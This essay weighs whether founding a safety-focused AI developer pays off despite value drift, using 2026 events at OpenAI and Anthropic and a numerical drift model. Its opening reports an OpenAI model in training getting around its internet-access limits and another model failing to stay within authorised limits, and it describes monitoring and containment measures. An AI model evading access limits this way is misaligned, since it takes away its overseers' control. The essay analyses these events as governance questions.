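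On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

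The two halts lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more. The company was losing billions of dollars a quarter and struggling to raise money, so it badly needed a new model to sell.

A developer that cared only about its reputation would probably have paused in August, when Congress and the press were asking what had gone wrong. It is less clear that it would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. News of that decision came out through the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI did not stage it as a public gesture. But another rogue model so soon after the Hugging Face incident could have hurt the business badly, so a purely selfish company also had a reason to wait.

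In November, OpenAI gave a fuller account of its precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company said a model now has to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees and then to public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. It also monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools. According to IT之家, a new system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds if staff order a halt.

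These changes are expensive, and OpenAI admitted that they slow its releases. They also continue after press attention has faded, which makes them better evidence of changed conduct than a two-week pause. Their weak point is that managers could decide alone, in some cases, whether a model's protections are sufficient, because OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions.

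OpenAI's treatment of the people who assess these dangers is harder to judge. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biology and hacking. OpenAI said these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

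The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Specialists may do better work alongside the engineers who build the safeguards, but the risk is that nobody considers a model's dangers in combination, for example when it is moderately good at both hacking and avoiding supervision. The Financial Times linked the change to streamlining before a share sale, which would be a poor reason for it, but nobody appears to have lost a job. The change is weak evidence of drift because we don't know how many people do this work now or whether they can still delay a launch.

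Outsiders may soon be able to check more of the developers' conduct. OpenAI has given four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models, data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that the arrangement also supports its commitments under a White House accord. It named the four organisations in the same week California sued it.

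Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated the 2025 agreement over OpenAI's structure, alleges in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 involving a loss of control. He blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If they hold up, its new precautions will look more like a late correction than evidence that it had been careful all along.

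### Calls to slow down, and Anthropic's speed

Anthropic's statements about slowing down became stronger during 2026. In June, it said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

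Amodei went further in November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In a message quoted by the Hindustan Times, he promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He said the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

He did not make this promise depend on rivals, so it sounds much like the commitment Anthropic dropped in February. But he named no threshold, and Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough. He also made the promise in front of new shareholders, who could have reacted badly, although the shares rose by more than a third that day.

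About two weeks earlier, METR had published the best outside evidence on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

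METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR estimated that this score was rising about 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

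Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on ordinary work.

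METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that estimate was. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity.

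This does not strictly contradict Amodei's essay, in which he asked the whole industry to slow down and did not say that Anthropic would do so alone. METR's assessment also covered a year of progress, and only its last seven weeks came after the essay. It could not have tested the November promise, because Amodei had not yet made it.

But there was no visible slowdown either. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. Some of that work must have begun before the essay. Going fast would also be less worrying if safety research were speeding up as much, but Amodei himself argued that safety measures needed time to catch up.

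#### What Anthropic told the public

METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

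The public statement matched the central estimate, so it wasn't false, but METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had also found that the company did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Both objections are that Anthropic sounded more reassuring than its evidence allowed.

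The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy also uses it as the threshold for automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic could honestly disagree.

If Anthropic agrees, its two narrow promises to delay could apply. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. That analysis will be a good test of whether the February rewrite made such admissions easier, as Holden Karnofsky hoped.

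Outsiders know about the gap between the two August reports only because Anthropic let METR see both and publish its conclusions. A company that cared only about looking safe would have had reason to refuse. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may like hearing that it is improving its models twice as fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

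In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that they might have helped other developers go faster. Helping other developers go faster is a real safety concern, but Anthropic would have made much the same redactions if it had cared only about commercial sensitivity. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

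### Which way conduct moved

Developers' conduct became more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI became more willing to restrict or withhold models they had already built, and both allowed more outside scrutiny. The evidence of carelessness is strongest at xAI, but that carelessness is hard to call drift. Google DeepMind's public record for these years is too thin to show a trend.

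The evidence for drift is strongest in the developers' progress towards their next models. Anthropic was building faster than ever by its own measures. OpenAI said in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*), but it still aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An automated researcher supervised by humans would not break that rule, but it would bring OpenAI closer to being able to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement.

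Concern for reputation alone could explain the public calls to slow down, OpenAI's August pause, and probably the restriction of Mythos. It could also explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but less well. Of these actions, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the one a developer concerned only with its image would have been least likely to take.

Even that refusal lost the company money and political favour but did not slow its work. OpenAI did accept a delay, but only after a public failure. Neither company is yet known to have held back its own research for long while rivals were close and nothing had recently gone wrong. The entry argument depends most on a careful developer handling that situation well.

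## How far drift discounts the case for founding a careful developer

A careful developer may have stopped being careful by the time it has to hold back its own research with rivals close behind. The risk of such drift makes founding a careful developer less valuable, but not necessarily a mistake. A simple model can show how much drift it would take for founding one to do more harm than good. The model and its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. It is mainly useful for identifying which disagreements change the answer.

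The model has five quantities:

- p is the chance that the developer is still careful at the decisive time, when it has a model that could do catastrophic harm and must choose whether to go on.
- q is the chance that it is at the frontier by then.
- B is the gain if it is at the frontier and careful, compared with a world in which nobody founded it.
- L is the loss if it is at the frontier and no longer careful.
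- C is the cost of speeding up the race by entering it, which the world pays even if the developer fails.

The value of founding the developer, V, is then:

V = q[pB − (1 − p)L] − C

Let h be the drift rate, roughly the chance each year that a careful developer stops being careful. If h stays the same for T years, the chance that the developer is still careful at the end is p = e^(−hT). A drift rate of 0.1 means a careful developer has about a 9.5% chance of drifting each year, and a rate of 0.2 means about 18%.

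Suppose B = 10, L = 2, C = 1 and q = 0.5, and the decisive time comes eight years after the founding. At a drift rate of 0.1 a year, the developer has a 45% chance of still being careful then. If it reaches the frontier, the expected gain is 4.5 and the expected loss is 1.1, for a net gain of 3.4. It has an even chance of reaching the frontier, which reduces the expected net gain to 1.7. Subtracting the harm from a faster race (C) leaves 0.7.

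| Drift rate (h) | Chance of still being careful after eight years (p) | Value of founding (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.7 |
| About 0.14 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.8 |

A drift rate of 0.1 removes more than four-fifths of the value of founding a careful developer. The reduction is this large because drift turns a possible gain into a possible loss, while the harm from the faster race stays the same.

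Raising q, the chance of reaching the frontier, from 50% to 60% adds only about 0.3 to the value of founding the developer at a drift rate of 0.1, and almost nothing at 0.2. Founders tend to worry most about q, because a developer that falls behind can't do much good. But if they get that increase by taking money or cutting corners in ways that lower p from 45% to 40%, they gain nothing. If p is below one in six, raising q lowers the value of founding the developer, because it would probably do harm once it reached the frontier.

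The length of the wait matters as much as the drift rate. At a rate of 0.1, the value reaches zero after eleven years, which is about how old OpenAI is now. A developer founded closer to the decisive time has fewer years in which to drift, but it also has fewer years to do useful research and needs a great deal of money immediately.

### Value drift in philanthropy

People who study long-term giving already use this kind of calculation. A philanthropist can spend money now or invest it and give away more later, but whoever controls the money later may have different values. The economist Philip Trammell concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

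*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on the same problem, multiplies future benefits by a factor that shrinks over time in the same way as p. The factor accounts for value drift, extinction, expropriation (seizure of the money) and changes in the opportunities to do good. The essay quotes a "very tentative" estimate from Trammell that long-lasting institutions lose their money or their values at a rate of half a percent a year. He based it on a cursory look at foundations and similar institutions from the past thousand years that were meant to last and had fairly well-defined values.

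Individuals seem to drift much faster. The essay puts their rate at about 10% a year, partly because surveys of effective altruists suggested that about 60% were still involved after four or five years. In one person's circle of contacts, only 45% were still involved after five years, a rate of about 16% a year. The samples are small and informal, and some people who stopped answering surveys may still have been giving.

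With Trammell's half a percent, the value of founding the AI developer in the example would be 3.8, almost as high as with no drift. With the individuals' 10%, it would be 0.7. So a lot depends on whether an AI developer is more like an old foundation or a young idealist. Like a foundation, a developer has a written purpose and a legal structure, but it has to keep persuading investors, customers and staff to choose it over its rivals, while a foundation can live off its endowment. Half a percent is therefore probably far too low.

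This estimate of drift may be too low even for foundations. A commenter on the essay objected that many institutions have lasted for centuries only by completely changing their values. The Catholic Church, for example, now promotes quite different things than it did in the eleventh century. Counting surviving institutions therefore underestimates drift. The same mistake is easy to make with AI developers, since OpenAI could keep its name and grow every year whether or not it stayed careful.

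A charitable fund can also protect itself against drift in ways that a developer can't. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* treated value drift as a meaningful risk, but one that a well-designed fund could mostly avoid, for instance by being legally required to pay its money out to charities. A court can check whether a fund has done that. A duty to be careful with a model nobody has built yet is much harder to write into a deed. A fund that drifts also usually wastes money, whereas a developer that drifts may do active harm, which is why the model includes L.

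Trammell made another point that supports entry in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*. Uncertainty about the drift rate makes waiting more attractive than it seems, because a fund's expected lifespan is longer if the rate might be close to zero or might be high than if it is known to be middling. The same holds for developers. If h is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the average chance that a developer is still careful after eight years is 60%, compared with 45% if h is certainly 0.1. The value of founding rises from 0.7 to 1.6. Someone who has no idea how fast developers drift should therefore not just use a middling guess.

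### Careful and at the frontier

In the formula, p must be the chance that a developer is careful given that it has reached the frontier. This can be quite different from the chance for a typical developer of the same age, because developers that reach the frontier are not typical.

Imagine 100 developers that all start out careful and drift at a rate of 0.1 per year. After eight years, 45 are still careful and 55 are not. Suppose caution slows a company down, so that 40% of the careful developers reach the frontier and 60% of the others do. Then 18 careful and 33 careless developers reach it. That is about half of the original 100, as before, but only 35% of those at the frontier are careful. The value of founding a careful developer falls from 0.7 to about 0.1.

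The commenter who raised the example of the Church similarly argued that an organisation that stays true to its values has to compete with others that don't accept that constraint, and that it may outlast its old rivals and then lose to new ones.

But caution might also help a company succeed. Customers want reliable models, and some of the best researchers would rather work somewhere they trust. If the two percentages in the example were swapped, 55% of the developers at the frontier would be careful and the value would be 1.3. Anthropic's commercial success is some evidence that a reputation for caution doesn't make a company fail, though it doesn't show whether caution helped Anthropic on balance.

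Success also changes the developer, because it brings much of the pressure from investors, rivals and staff wealth. Suppose the drift rate is 0.05 a year for four quiet years and 0.2 a year for four years at the frontier. An observer who assumed the quiet rate would hold for all eight years would put the chance of lasting carefulness at 67% and the value of founding at 2.0. The true figures are 37% and 0.2. So a young developer's good behaviour, even if sincere, is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

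Philanthropists have the same problem with large funds. In the 80,000 Hours interview, a host suggested that a huge endowment would attract people who wanted to take it over. Trammell agreed that the risk of losing the money might grow with the size of the fund, but was not sure. A bigger fund can also spend more on lawyers and on experts who design rules to stop it drifting. A rich AI developer could do the same, if the people running it still wanted to prevent drift.

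### Developers that become careful again

Drift could reverse, a possibility left out of the model so far. A company can hire a more cautious chief executive, be alarmed by a test result or come under a strict new law. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 may be an early sign of a reversal, if they were more than a response to bad publicity.

Let r be the recovery rate, the yearly chance that a careless developer becomes careful again. The chance of being careful after T years is then:

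p = r/(h + r) + [h/(h + r)] × e^(−(h + r)T)

With a drift rate of 0.2 and a recovery rate of 0.1, p after eight years is 39%, compared with 20% without recovery, and the value of founding rises from −0.8 to about 0.4. In the long run p settles at one-third, because developers drift twice as fast as they recover. One-third is also the break-even point in this example, so the value of founding falls toward zero but never turns negative. If the recovery rate is only 0.05, p after eight years is 31% and the value is slightly negative.

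A recovery rate of 0.1 means a careless developer takes ten years on average to become careful again. Recovery could take even longer, because many of the cautious staff most likely to lead it may have left. A legal structure can help if it gives somebody outside the company enough power to insist on change, as California and Delaware did with OpenAI's restructuring.

The strength of the entry argument also depends on what triggers the recovery. If developers mostly become careful after something has gone badly wrong, the recovery rate will look high in a period of small accidents, but recovery will come too late if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. A recovery that begins because a developer worries about its own test results supports the entry argument much more strongly than one that begins with a lawsuit.

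### What outlasts drift

Some benefits of a careful developer survive even if the developer later changes for the worse, so the value should include them as an added term, G. If a developer's early work gave G a value of 0.8 on the same scale, that would be just enough to cancel the loss at a drift rate of 0.2.

Published research is the simplest example, but safety research can also speed up the race. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. They wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. The method also made language models far more pleasant to use, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. This research probably belongs partly in G and partly in C.

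#### Did rivals copy the safety frameworks?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. They write that many of these companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's example has already changed how the industry describes its risks, and a change at Anthropic alone can't undo that.

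But the companies had other reasons to produce similar documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR's own work earlier in 2023, so some of the similarity may come from a common source. Governments also pressed for such policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to set out their policies on responsible scaling. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more agreed later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

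The texts give some clues about who borrowed from whom. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon's has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, much as OpenAI's original framework did. Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks look more like these than like Anthropic's, which had numbered safety levels. Several companies also set one threshold for helping a novice make a known weapon and another for helping an expert make a new one. They could have copied this from each other or got it from the same small group of biosecurity experts.

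The general idea spread quickly, but Anthropic was only one of several organizations that spread it. Anthropic deserves most credit for showing that a company could publish such a policy and still compete. METR and the two governments might have spread the idea without Anthropic, but probably later and with less precedent to cite.

It is also easier to get rivals to adopt the format of a safety policy than conditions for halting development. METR found that all twelve frameworks included safeguards for released models, but only eight set such conditions. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which are real problems but not the ones that made people want to found careful developers.

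If the spread of frameworks was worth 1 in total and Anthropic was responsible for 40% of it, the break-even drift rate would rise from about 0.14 to about 0.17. That increase is useful, but founding a developer that drifts at 0.2 still wouldn't break even. Any loosening that rivals copy from Anthropic's 2026 rewrite would lower the break-even rate again.

#### Did lawmakers copy them?

Laws are harder to reverse than voluntary policies, so influence on lawmakers could be the most durable gain from founding a careful developer. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53's wording supports this, since it requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it mentions thresholds with several tiers.

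The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may have preserved a commitment that Anthropic dropped. Developers that sign the Code must define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached. Anthropic's first policy contained a similar promise to define safety levels one step ahead, which the company later removed. The Code's requirement may have originated independently, since regulators in many industries ask companies to plan ahead. But if it came from Anthropic's policy, the policy produced a gain that outlasted the company's own commitment.

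Anthropic has pushed lawmakers both toward and away from stricter safety rules. In 2024, California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over inadequate safety plans before any harm occurred. Anthropic opposed the original version, arguing that safety practices were too new for the state to prescribe, and asked for a law that penalised companies mainly after a catastrophe. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

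If voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a milder alternative and a stricter law would otherwise have passed, the frameworks did less good than they appear to. Whether this happened is hard to judge because several other companies opposed SB 1047 more strongly than Anthropic did. Without Anthropic, the bill would have had one fewer critic, but it would also have lacked a leading developer willing to say anything good about it.

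### Did careful founders speed up the race?

Critics of the entry argument think that safety-minded people made the race much faster, which would make C large. Their main evidence predates Anthropic. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and several of Anthropic's other founders worked on those models. In 2019, when doctoral students at top universities considered ten chips a luxury, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to provide. Some of his colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

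He thought OpenAI should build larger models as quickly as possible but delay releasing them, so that it had time to make them safe before anyone else caught up. The plan depended on OpenAI's leaders holding the models back, but in June 2020 they began selling access to GPT-3. The team had also helped rivals by publishing. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders co-wrote a paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so any company that read it could see what to spend money on.

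DeepMind responded to GPT-3 by putting more resources into language models. But Google's leaders did not back a plan to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and big Chinese companies were slow to commit too. Critics conclude that nobody else was about to build such models on that scale, and some guess that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. That is only a guess, but Google's hesitation makes it harder to claim that someone else would have done the same thing at the same time.

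#### The reply that others would have done it

The usual reply, that others would have built large language models anyway, is probably true in the long run. Google invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and published it in 2017, and computing power was getting cheaper every year. But careful founders could still have changed when the models arrived. If they brought dangerous models forward by two years, C is whatever safety researchers and governments could have done with that time.

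The reply is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the entry argument. Founders say that their group is good enough to reach the frontier and change what happens there. A group that good would probably also affect how fast the frontier moves. Founders can answer that many groups could scale up a model but few would do so carefully. That position is coherent, but it would be more convincing if rivals had been racing to scale before OpenAI showed them that it worked.

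Some people at OpenAI went further and argued that speed could improve safety. If AI research went slowly while chips kept improving, someone could eventually use a large stock of idle computing power to make a sudden leap. Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made this argument for starting sooner and progressing more gradually. If that is right, C could be close to zero or even negative. But the argument assumes that AI companies use up spare chips without causing anyone to make more. In practice, Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI and Nvidia increased its production, so the race also increased the supply of computing power.

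#### OpenAI and Anthropic had different effects

GPT-3 is evidence about the harm of founding OpenAI, and it should not count again in full against Anthropic. When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI already had the method, the money and Microsoft's computers. Anthropic then held back its first version of Claude, so it was OpenAI that started the AI boom with ChatGPT.

Anthropic's contribution came afterwards. In spring 2023, it told potential investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would cost about $1 billion over 18 months. That July, it released a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024, it became the first major developer to release a model that could operate a computer by itself. OpenAI and Google would surely have kept racing each other in 2023 without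 Anthropic, but it is less obvious that they would have moved so quickly into agents and automated coding, where Anthropic often led. Anthropic's pace in 2026 gives them another reason to hurry.

#### How bad a drifted developer would be

The answer also depends heavily on L. The table below gives the highest drift rate at which founding the developer still breaks even, with B = 10, q = 0.5 and T = 8 as before.

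| | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| L = 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| L = 10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

An L of zero means the drifted developer is no worse than whoever would have held its place, which is a natural assumption if the founders were right that a careless company would otherwise be there. L could even be negative, because a developer that has lost some of its caution may still be more careful than, for example, xAI. If the developer keeps a fifth of its original benefit, so that L = −2, founding it never does net harm in this example, however fast it drifts.

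L is large if the drifted developer adds a strong competitor instead of replacing one. The developer could also do more damage than an openly careless company, because cautious researchers still trust it enough to join and politicians accept assurances from it that they would have questioned from a rival. If L is large, even a drift rate of 0.07 would be too high at a typical cost.

The industry's history makes it hard to believe that a new developer would simply replace an older one. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leadership. Each new company was supposed to be the careful alternative, but the older ones stayed in the field. By 2021 there were three strong developers where there might have been one or two. A fourth, founded because the first three had drifted, would probably have to compete with all of them.

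### What a handful of companies can reveal

The break-even drift rate in the main example is about 0.14, but the record is too short and too disputed to show whether real developers drift faster than that. OpenAI is about eleven years old and Anthropic about five, and outsiders disagree about whether either has drifted. The table shows three readings of their histories, each with a standard 95% interval for small counts.

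| Reading of the record | Careful years observed | Estimated drift rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has drifted | 16 | 0 | 0 to 0.23 |
| OpenAI drifted in its eighth year and Anthropic has not | 13 | 0.08 | 0.002 to 0.43 |
| OpenAI drifted in its eighth year and Anthropic in its fifth | 13 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.56 |

All three intervals contain 0.14, so someone who is certain that both companies have drifted, or that neither has, still can't be sure whether founding the next one is a good bet.

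Adding other companies doesn't help much, because Google DeepMind's record is too thin and xAI was never clearly careful. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat OpenAI and Anthropic as independent, although Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the two companies compete for the same staff and customers. If both changed in 2026, that might be one industry-wide event rather than two separate failures.

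Even a much larger sample might not settle the matter. In an online dispute related to Trammell's work, *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, one participant wrote that if a billion waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) had failed, a new one could still have a reasonable chance of lasting a thousand years. The old ones may not have been built to last, or may have faced dangers that no longer exist.

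A new AI developer could claim to have learned from OpenAI's failures, and it would have a point. It could adopt a stronger trust, sell fewer shares or write its pause rules more carefully. But every founder can make this claim, and Anthropic's founders did. The claim should count for more when the new design removes a pressure that demonstrably caused trouble before. A company that never needed outside investors would meet that test, but one that only wrote a better mission statement would not.

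### Founding, funding and joining

These decisions differ in how easily people can undo them, so the same uncertainty about drift should affect them differently. Suppose again that drift rates of 0 and 0.2 are equally likely. A founder who can't turn back would get 1.6 on average. Someone who could find out the rate and withdraw without losing anything if it was high would get 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 2. In practice, people lose something by withdrawing and don't know the rate that well, but the easier it is to withdraw, the more risk they can reasonably take.

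Founding a developer is the hardest choice to undo. A founder can resign, but the company keeps its staff, computers and investors, and its rivals have already sped up in response. So founders should go ahead only if the answer is clearly positive under pessimistic assumptions, including a p that accounts for the pressures of success. They also have the best opportunity to improve p, because they choose the legal structure before anyone has shares to protect. In the main example, halving the drift rate from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 1.5, while doubling the chance of reaching the frontier from 50% to 100% at the higher drift rate adds only 0.2. This suggests giving up some growth for a structure that is harder to escape, though most investors will recommend roughly the opposite.

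Early funders are in nearly the same position. In 2017, the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined the board as part of the arrangement. The grant gave the foundation some influence for a few years, but the foundation could not take the money back when OpenAI changed its structure. An investor can sell shares later, but the developer keeps the money and the buyer may care less about safety. A funder who worries about drift should pay in stages and attach conditions to each later payment.

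Funders also have to judge whether the founders were careful to begin with. The model so far applies only to founders who were. If a funder is only 80% sure that they were careful, the value at a drift rate of 0.1 falls from 0.7 to about 0.2.

Backing an established developer is a different decision. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion around its listing, so one more sympathetic investor makes almost no difference to whether it reaches the frontier and little difference to how fast the race goes. Such an investor mostly has to decide whether owning the shares will distort their judgement about the company.

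People thinking about joining can also set aside most of the harm from founding the developer, because it exists whether or not they work there. In the main example, a developer already at the frontier does more good than harm if p is above 17%, whereas founding it is justified only if p is above 33%. Someone can therefore consistently think that nobody should have founded Anthropic and still take a job there. But it matters which job they take. A researcher who publishes a way to detect deception in AI models leaves something useful behind if the company drifts, while an engineer who makes training 10% faster has sped up the race, and the company keeps the improvement after she leaves.

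Employees can leave at any time, and they see more of the evidence than outsiders do, but the option to leave helps only if they would use it. Leaving is harder for employees who own shares, have friends at the company or believe things would be worse without them, and each compromise may look small at the time. One remedy is for employees to write down before they start what would count as drift, such as a skipped safety review or a safety team that loses its computing power, and give the list to a friend outside the company. The friend can then ask them every six months whether anything on the list has happened.
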